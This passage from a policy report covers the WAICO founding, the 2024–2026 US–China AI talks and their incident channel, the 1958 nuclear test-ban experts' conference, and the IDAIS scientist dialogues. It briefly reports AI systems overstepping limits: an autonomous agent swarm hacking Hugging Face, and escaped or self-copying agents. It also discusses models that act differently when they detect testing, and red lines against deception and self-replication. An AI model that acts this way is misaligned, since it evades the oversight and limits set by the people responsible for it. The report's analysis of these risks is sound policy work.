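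Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at one meeting on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

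WAICO's council makes decisions, and its secretariat carries them out. Any state may join, and the council can admit observers. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities for WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): training people and widening access to AI, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The agreement also includes a promise to reduce risks, but none of the three priorities is about testing dangerous models.

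China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later Guo said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was "taking the lead" in ratifying, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*. WAICO had a treaty, a host city and a growing membership, but it was not yet operating, since Guo said it still had to be got "up and running".

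### Chinese influence and Western clubs

SESEC listed 37 members in August. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or any G7 country. Thirteen are African, compared with twelve of the signatories on the published list from the New Delhi summit. The members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, according to a Chinese estimate, although China accounts for much of that.

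Critics see WAICO as a way for China to spread its rules and products. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) says the organisation shows Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and asks whether members will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards.

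This could happen without any pressure from Beijing. A country with few AI specialists might take Chinese models, data-centre equipment and training as a package, along with the technical guidelines written for them. Switching later would mean retraining staff and replacing equipment. Countries that buy the American package would face a similar problem.

China replies that Western governments have shut other countries out. Fu complained in Paris that "some major countries are attempting to shut down collaborative platforms", and said American efforts to block Chinese technology had poisoned the atmosphere. Xi presented WAICO at a conference as a response to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same conference that AI could not be left to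 "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

The complaint about exclusion is partly fair, because China was absent from the testing session at Bletchley Park and most developing countries have no seat in the G7 or the OECD. But exclusion does not make a Chinese-led alternative neutral. China proposed WAICO, hosts its headquarters and has far more AI expertise than most of its members. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large enough to resist guidelines they dislike, if the council's rules give them real influence. Smaller members would probably need help from outside China to judge whether the guidelines suit them.

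## Official talks between the United States and China

Despite their opposing views of global governance, the United States and China have talked directly about AI's risks, first in Geneva in May 2024 and not again until 2026, around a series of presidential summits. China's science ministry took part in the Geneva talks, but by September 2026 trade and finance officials were conducting most of the discussions.

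| Meeting | Who led | Result on AI | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | US National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Exchange of views | China objected to them |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Agreement to open a government dialogue | Apparently outside the new trade boards |
| New York, 20–21 September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent and Trade Representative Greer; Vice Premier He Lifeng | American proposal for incident alerts | The United States kept them off the agenda |
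| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | SI Dialogue and incident channel | Not in the published AI terms |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Unresolved; the United States had tightened them three days earlier |

### Who was in the room in Geneva

Accounts of the technical expertise at the Geneva meeting differ. A Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), describes a "mismatch" between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society argues that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" because diplomats and generalists from the National Security Council (NSC) staffed the channel.

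According to the White House's official summary of the talks, or readout, Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team. It also included officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, MOST, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator (CAC), the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. China's readout, as summarised in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, shows that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with the technical ministries in support.

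MacCarthy and Schonander are right that diplomats led the Chinese side, but they leave out the four ministries and agencies that fund, plan or regulate AI. Asia Society gives too little credit to Chhabra and Center, who both held technology posts, but it is probably right that the people who test models were missing. The Commerce Department sent officials, but the White House did not say whether any came from the department's AI Safety Institute.

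MacCarthy and Schonander also blame the mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade. Both sides contributed to the drift, the Americans by complaining about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese by objecting to restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs offers a better explanation for China's choice of leader: Beijing treated the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel on security risks.

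The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already wanted to keep humans in control, so the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

Asia Society says the channel collapsed after the change of president mainly because it was staffed by generalists. A simpler explanation is that the new administration had little interest in it. Geopolitechs describes Trump's officials as lukewarm and more concerned with chips and computing power. Technical staff might not have saved the channel, since the same administration soon removed "safety" from the name of its own testing agency.

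### AI joins the trade talks

Fear of AI-assisted hacking revived the subject of official talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Anthropic gave access to organisations that needed to protect their systems, and by July these numbered 150 in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Chinese institutions presumably run some of the same software, which gave Beijing a practical reason to want official contact.

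Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Before the meeting, The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported analysts as saying that both leaders were worried about autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and AI-designed bioweapons. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to a government dialogue, but the White House made no matching announcement. Asia Society takes this difference as an early sign that Washington was less prepared institutionally. Trump's doubts may explain it better. He told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but found them hard to propose "when we are competing with each other".

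Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to stop non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups, from getting hold of powerful models.

The Beijing summit also led to new boards for trade and investment. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged that the Board of Trade was meant for "non-sensitive goods" and left out AI, advanced chips and export controls. Four months later, however, the trade negotiators were discussing AI.

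The two sides met on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met with Vice Premier He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Working-level teams continued the talks on Monday. Press accounts name no science adviser, science ministry or testing agency among the participants.

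The agenda covered AI, trade and rare earths. Bessent said he expected to discuss both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which stay on a company's servers (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). American officials reportedly also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although China has consistently wanted to revisit them.

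At the meeting, the United States proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty. Li said the talks had been "not bad", but China did not say whether it accepted the proposal.

The two sides met despite a new dispute. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

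### The September agreement

Within a week, China had accepted the idea of a channel. The American terms are in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a White House fact sheet on Xi's state visit. The governments would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange by November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

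The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's State Council then published almost identical terms, but used "AI" throughout and named the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also uses "AI". The disagreement over the name does little harm in itself, but it shows that the two governments issued separate announcements, which leaves each free to describe the agreement in its own terms.

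CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS that the summit had produced no major breakthrough but that its working groups might keep disputes from escalating. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

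### Shenzhen and the missing session

Bessent said in a speech on the 10th that the Shenzhen summit in November would advance the SI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue held its own session. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents spoke for about an hour on 19 November, beside the APEC summit. Reuters' account of the results, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no separate AI session, no delegation and no exchange on testing. China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade had met for the first time on 13 November, by video, and a formal AI session would probably have received a similar announcement.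 But officials could have met quietly, or the governments could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised. No list of participants has been published, so it is also unclear whether MOST or CAISI was involved.

Bessent did report one result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The narrower version might allow a drone to pick its own target in the middle of a battle, which the first version would forbid.

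This account comes from Bessent. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement covered less but was clearer, since it concerned a single decision that very few people can make. Outsiders would struggle to check either promise, because a weapon looks the same whether an officer studied its target for an hour or approved it in a second.

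Chips remained a separate dispute. On 16 November the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

### Who can test, who can decide and who negotiates

Asia Society's expertise-authority gap would matter if, for example, the two governments agreed to compare how they test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Bessent could accept the idea, but he would need CAISI to explain the tests, and security officials would want to decide what a Chinese visitor could see. If a test showed that a model was dangerous, CAISI could only recommend a response. He Lifeng would face the same split between testers and regulators in Beijing.

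| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests frontier models | CAISI; the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and laboratories; the NSA for cyber risks | State-backed institutes, including several members of CnAISDA |
| Who can decide what happens to a model | No single agency; Commerce can restrict foreign access; the president | CAC clears public AI services; the industry ministry guides companies; the Party leadership |
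| Who negotiated in 2024 | NSC and State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Who negotiated in September 2026 | Treasury and the trade representative | A vice premier and a trade negotiator |

Some of the most relevant American expertise is hard to share with China. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has worked with the national laboratories in a Top Secret setting to check Anthropic's models for help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The scientists who ran these tests could describe little of their work to a Chinese counterpart, even though Asia Society suggests that nuclear and biological risks might be the easiest early topic, since neither government wants knowledge of such weapons to reach third parties.

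Cybersecurity concerns revived the talks, but the subject is even harder to discuss. Asia Society lists it among the risks that both sides already recognise, but warns that Chinese hacking of American infrastructure makes it especially sensitive. An American expert who explained which attacks a model can carry out would be telling a suspected attacker which methods work.

The power to make decisions about frontier models can also come from trade law. On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export control order to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with safeguards that Anthropic had just released. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from public use altogether, and the government later lifted the controls on that model. An executive order issued the same month covers testing models before release, but companies take part voluntarily.

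Diplomats are usually not experts in the technology they negotiate over. Nuclear negotiators could consult government laboratories that knew the technology as well as anyone. Private companies know the most about frontier AI models, and the government agencies that come closest to matching their knowledge have little standing in diplomacy.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose pairing senior officials with technical experts from both countries' relevant agencies. They cite a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. The United States would then need to send someone with comparable authority, and both officials would need specialists with them. The Asia Society expects a looser structure to emerge over a year or two, with expert bodies exchanging methods under the supervision of political and security officials. Either arrangement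 would give testing agencies a regular place in the talks, which the 2026 meetings have not visibly done.

### Why the Treasury leads

The Treasury has little history in AI policy, but Trump put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations that produced the AI dialogue. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer were "the point guys on China". Bessent also has a long-standing interest in AI, according to Asia Society, and had helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led AI discussions at a G20 meeting in September but not the ones with China.

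Science agencies gain something from Bessent's role in the talks, because an agreement between him and his counterpart is more likely to be carried out than one between a science adviser and a vice minister of science. Bessent is close to the president, and his counterpart is a vice premier with far more power over Chinese ministries than the diplomats in Geneva had.

CAISI now depends on another department for a place in the talks. Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to handle all the agencies that want to take part. CAISI is his obvious source of testers, but including it is awkward because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls that Washington wants to keep out of the talks. Bessent and Lutnick have publicly disagreed over those controls, though Bessent later played this down. Asia Society considers Kratsios a possible participant, but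 notes that he has not focused much on governing frontier models.

The link to trade creates another risk. The tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it breaks down, the officials responsible for AI warnings will also be fighting over tariffs. A channel run by technical staff might be easier to keep open during such a dispute, although the fate of the Geneva talks shows that political leaders can end any channel.

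### What the incident channel would have to do

The governments have agreed on less than the word "hotline" suggests.

| Question | Both governments agreed | The United States proposed or described | Outside experts suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Yes, for AI incidents | A direct line for prompt warnings | |
| What triggers a notice? | Not defined | Incidents serious enough to be national security events | Agreed classes of incident |
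| Who sends and receives it? | Not stated | Not stated | Named points of contact |
| What happens next? | Not stated | Perhaps later, protocols for the gravest threats | Emergency procedures |

The experts' suggestions come mainly from Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed. The later protocols are Bessent's idea. Anadolu Agency reported that he had in mind uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber or biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

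An incident in July 2026 shows how much depends on what triggers a call between the two governments. A swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It is unclear whether this was a national security event, and for which country. Americans might have treated it as a crime or a company's mistake, while Chinese officials might have wanted to know at once, in case the agents were still active or had reached Chinese systems. The United States would have had no reason to call under a narrow trigger. But software flaws and attacks are so common that a broad trigger could lead the two governments to send each other more notices than anyone would read.

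Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the form of a notice is just as unclear. A useful notice would have to describe what the model did, whether it was still running and how to recognise it. These details might expose a flaw that the receiving government could exploit, or reveal how the sender detected the problem. Officials would therefore be tempted to send something too vague to act on.

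The sending government might not know about an incident in time, either. A company would usually notice first, and it would have commercial and legal reasons to investigate before telling anybody. Its government would then have to confirm the facts and decide whether to warn a rival. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that the plan left out private companies. Unless companies have a duty to report incidents, governments might have no warnings to send, even if the channel works.

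The government receiving a warning needs someone who can understand it and believe it. A Treasury official could pass on a warning about a model that copies itself between servers, but would need a technical colleague to judge whether it made sense. CAISI could make that judgment in Washington. In Beijing, a CnAISDA member, the national computer emergency centre or a security ministry might do it. As of mid-November, EconoTimes had found no public statement on what either government would do after an alert.

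No government will announce its own covert operation, so the channel can cover only accidents and attacks by other groups. It could still help during an attack of unknown origin, because each side could ask whether the other was responsible. Sun argues that such early contact would clarify facts and intentions when miscalculation is the main danger. But a denial would be useful only to the extent that the other side trusted it, because a guilty government would also deny involvement.

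### The unanswered calls of 1999

In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States said the bombing was an accident, but American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts when they tried. Lim and Kok cite this failure in questioning whether a new communication line would work better than earlier ones.

The Americans had an urgent message and knew whom they wanted to reach. Chinese officials probably did not want to speak before their leaders had settled on a response, and accepting a quick apology might have looked weak. Better equipment would not have overcome that reluctance. The AI channel, in the form agreed in September, would work no better, because neither government has publicly promised to answer, named anyone to do so or set a time limit.

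Silence is more dangerous during an AI incident than it was after the bombing. China already knew that its embassy had been hit, and waiting a day did not let the damage spread. A warning about an escaped agent might be the first news of the problem, and an hour's delay could matter. The most useful remedy would be to separate technical warnings from political replies. A duty officer with standing permission to accept a notice, pass it to engineers and confirm receipt would not have to wait for a president to decide on a political reply. Sun's points of contact and emergency procedures could provide this, but only if both governments gave those officers authority before a crisis.

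### Are the talks worth having?

Many supporters of the talks want them because the two countries distrust each other. Sun says an alert system requires only that they admit shared weaknesses. His colleague Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied. Both work at a Tsinghua centre close to China's foreign policy establishment, so they are well placed to explain Beijing's case but not to judge it independently.

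Jeannette Chu, one of the former officials whom Chow quoted on the value of insight into Chinese AI, made the American case more bluntly. She called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" and spoke openly of exploiting China's vulnerabilities. Such aims give Washington a strong reason to attend and Beijing an equally strong one to say little.

It also supports the main security objection, which is that the United States would give away more than it learned, because its companies lead in AI. The danger varies with the subject. Telling China that an agent has escaped reveals little that a victim would not soon discover. Explaining the exact score at which American testers consider a model's cyberattack abilities dangerous could show what their tests catch and miss. The administration evidently shares this worry, since it keeps its cyber benchmark classified. Bessent's proposed exchange on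 testing would need firm limits set by people who understand the tests, which is another reason to include them in the talks.

Supporters also disagree about what to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the governments to define red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both plans too ambitious. They propose that each side describe how it tests and reduces a short list of risks, without trading concessions, and that red lines wait until there is some trust. Because such an exchange involves no commitments, neither side could cheat on it, but it also would not stop either country from releasing a dangerous model.

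McGuire agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that chip export controls should stay out of the talks. If the controls were negotiable, either government could withhold safety warnings until its commercial demands were met. But excluding them disadvantages China more than the United States. If Washington keeps tightening the controls while asking for information about Chinese models, Beijing may decide that the dialogue offers it too little.

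The more damaging objection is that the talks achieve almost nothing. Harjani expects little change in the competition, because companies in both countries will keep seeking an advantage. The record so far supports him. Two and a half years after Geneva, the governments had announced a dialogue, a channel with no public operating rules, and two statements about human control. The second statement is known through Bessent's account. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, replies that substance comes only after trust, and that nobody expected one meeting to solve everything.

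Chen's argument would be easier to accept if the 2026 meetings had begun practical work that requires little trust. Naming two contact points and sending a test message between them would take almost no effort and reveal no secrets. Trump and Xi could announce both steps at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again.

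## Talks between scientists: the nuclear test ban and today's unofficial dialogues

Scientists from rival countries have done the technical groundwork for a treaty before. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva and agreed within seven weeks on the design of a network to detect secret nuclear tests. New data undermined the design within months, and nobody built the network. Chinese and Western AI scientists now hold unofficial talks, and supporters often cite the Cold War as a precedent.

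### The 1958 Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests had created pressure for a ban. The US government wanted a way to detect cheating before it signed anything, while the Soviet government wanted a commitment to a ban first because it suspected that foreign inspectors would spy. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how, in April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused because he considered a ban a political rather than scientific matter. He agreed in May, but Soviet officials saw the meeting as a formality before a treaty that would follow in any case, while American officials wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

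Their choice of delegates reflected this. James Fisk, a member of the president's science advisory committee, led an American delegation of three scientists, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The Western countries formed a single team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*.

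The experts soon agreed that instruments could pick up tests in the air or the sea. Underground tests were harder to identify, because seismic waves are the only sign that reaches other countries, and earthquakes produce them too. To tell the two apart, the experts relied on the direction the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should move up first. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground at some stations should move down first. This method works only if several stations record the wave clearly, so identifying smaller tests requires more stations.

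The delegations proposed networks of very different sizes. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

| Proposal | Network | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 posts | Existing earthquake stations would be enough |
| American study | About 650 stations | Identifies 90% of events equal to 1 kiloton or more |
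| British | 160–170 land posts and ten ships | Identifies 90% of events equal to 5 kilotons or more |

The experts recommended a system close to the British one. The New Zealand Press Association's *Geneva Report* said at the time that each land post would have about ten seismographs and that posts would be 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometres apart. According to the experts' report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look just like a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit each of these sites and search 40 to 80 square miles.

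The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to trigger one. The Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

### New data and muffled explosions

The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the United States ran another test series there, Hardtack II, and two of its eight underground explosions produced usable data. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, presented the results to senior officials. Fisk told them the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data used in his conference's report, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

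The results suggested that explosions shook the ground less than the experts had assumed. A five-kiloton test would therefore resemble a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. American analysts now thought ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given size. The proposed network would identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than above five. An American delegate gave Tsarapkin this news in January 1959, a few weeks after the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that relied on the network.

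Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then worked out how a government might cheat. If it set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal could be up to 300 times weaker. A panel that Killian appointed thought the signal was more likely to be ten times weaker. Hans Bethe, who with Latter presented the theory to the Soviet delegation, recalled that the Russians seemed stunned to learn that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

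Small tests with conventional explosives supported the principle, but applying it was difficult. An American project to try it with a 100-ton explosion had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 and had not begun to build the cavity. Edward Teller, a leading opponent of the ban, had complained that the 1958 experts never discussed deliberate evasion. He was right that they should have, though evasion was harder than he implied.

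A second group of experts met in late 1959 to examine the new data. The Soviet delegates made the legalistic complaint that the American seismographs were not the model the 1958 conference had specified. They also had a serious complaint about the Americans' inclusion of stations at distances where seismic waves arrive weakly, which made the explosions look smaller on average. The group could not agree on a joint statement, so the Soviet, British and American delegations each attached their own.

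### A treaty that left out underground tests

Meanwhile, the diplomats argued about questions that seismic data could not settle. In February 1959 Tsarapkin objected to international staffing of the control posts, even in countries without nuclear weapons such as India and Sweden, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*. They also bargained over how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept. By early 1963 the United States wanted eight to ten, and Khrushchev offered two or three.

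In July 1963 Khrushchev agreed to a nuclear test ban that excluded underground tests. American negotiators in Moscow made a last attempt at a full ban. They had brought one seismologist, Frank Press, but their hosts said all the Soviet seismologists were away or unavailable. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no verification provisions, because each country could watch for such tests with its own instruments. Britain's science minister, Lord Hailsham, initialed the text. Over the next three decades, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests.

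The pessimistic estimates that had helped prevent a full ban were badly wrong. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales explain that by the early 1970s it was clear the true number was about zero. Even without the network proposed in 1958, monitoring met the standard the United States had wanted in 1963 by the end of that decade. With the network, it would have been about ten times better than that standard.

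### What the experts could settle

The Geneva scientists could agree on how seismic waves travel, which instruments to use and roughly what a network of a given size would detect, but they could not decide how many unexplained tremors a government should tolerate, because that depends on how much harm a secret test would do and how likely the other side is to attempt one. Richards and Zavales make the same distinction when they criticise an earlier American panel, which Bethe chaired, for judging the political advantages of a ban with no diplomats or political scientists among its members.

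The conference also treated an early estimate as final. It needed an agreed way to revise its figures when better data arrived, so that new evidence would not look like a change of position. By 1960 the negotiators had a more promising approach. The United States proposed banning underground tests large enough for instruments to identify, and lowering the size limit through joint research. The Soviet Union accepted the limit and the research, but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and would not accept a quota of inspections.

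The dispute did at least improve seismology. Before 1960, the United States spent only about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. Killian's panel recommended about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, and Congress provided about that much. One result was a standard network of about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

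Writers on AI tend to refer to the Cold War in general rather than the 1958 conference. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares today's dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists that began in the 1950s. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, argues that rival powers have contained nuclear and cyber threats before and need "the same instinct for survival" now.

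James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, disagrees. Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he replied, "The short answer is no," according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and he would start with standards and guidelines. Data were also lacking in 1958. That is a good reason to avoid fixed numerical limits for now, but it should not keep scientists from working together on measurement.

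In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official now at MIT, raises a more basic difference. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the beginning, but private companies developed AI with help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. A test ban needed the consent of a few nuclear-armed governments, while an AI agreement would also need companies to cooperate, or laws that make them.

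Dangerous AI models are also harder to detect from abroad. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away even if the tester wants to hide it, but a dangerous model produces no comparable signal. Foreign experts would need access to the model or the computers that run it, which is much closer to the inspections the Soviet Union refused than to seismic monitoring from a distance. Tests for AI models can also be out of date within months, whereas the properties of rock are stable.

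Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that American and Chinese experts compare how they test AI models that may behave differently when they detect a test. Tests could miss a dangerous ability in such a model, much as monitors could miss a nuclear explosion muffled by an underground cavity. But unlike a government that digs a cavity to hide an explosion, an AI developer might not know that anything was hidden.

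*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong, was published by the Tsinghua centre that takes part in unofficial talks with Americans. Dong writes that scientists can determine which abilities to test, what evidence to require before release, and how to run independent checks without exposing trade secrets, but that where to place the red lines remains partly a political question. The history of the test ban would suggest a similar division of work.

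### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Governments appointed the experts of 1958, but a think tank, university or charity usually organises today's unofficial talks, raising the money, choosing the place and inviting the participants. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), run by the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit. Four computer scientists convened the first one: Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

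Each dialogue has produced a joint statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* sets out the first four. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, reproduces the fifth.

| Dialogue | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
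| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between national safety authorities; proof of safety before developers release powerful models; research on verifying such claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before and after release; global red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate; systems designed for safety from the start |
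| London, April 2026 | A legal compact on testing and delaying models with dangerous hacking abilities; mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material |

The Beijing statement gave the most direct prohibitions. For example, it said that no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The Venice statement dealt with enforcement. Under it, national authorities would require developers to register powerful models and report incidents, and would agree in advance on "tripwires", signs of danger that call for a response. Developers of models above a set level of ability would have to present a strong case, open to independent audit, that those models were safe.

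The London statement was narrower and more urgent. The signatories predicted that criminals, terrorists and others with very limited means would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds that would trigger testing and delay release. They wanted these thresholds in law because voluntary promises were not enough. For models that anyone can download, they recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they admitted this would only slow the spread of that knowledge.

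The Shanghai meeting had dealt mainly with AI escaping human control, while the London meeting put more emphasis on people misusing it. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model ten days earlier, which made the danger of hacking hard to ignore. Misuse by terrorists and criminals is also easier for both governments to discuss, since neither has to admit that its own companies or armed forces are the problem.

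The organisers keep drafting separate from lobbying. According to their own account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the scientists in Venice wrote their statement in the first half of the event and then presented it to policy experts and former heads of state. This gave the politicians little chance to weaken the text, but also less reason to feel responsible for it.

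On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who IDAIS reports "expressed enthusiasm". Participants in the Shanghai dialogue also met senior officials and technology executives. TMTPost reported that Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton and other guests of a large AI conference that week.

Many of the same people met again in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan on the steering committee for that exchange's report. The committee also included Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Contributors spoke only for themselves, but because a serving official was involved, the exchange was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2.

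### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

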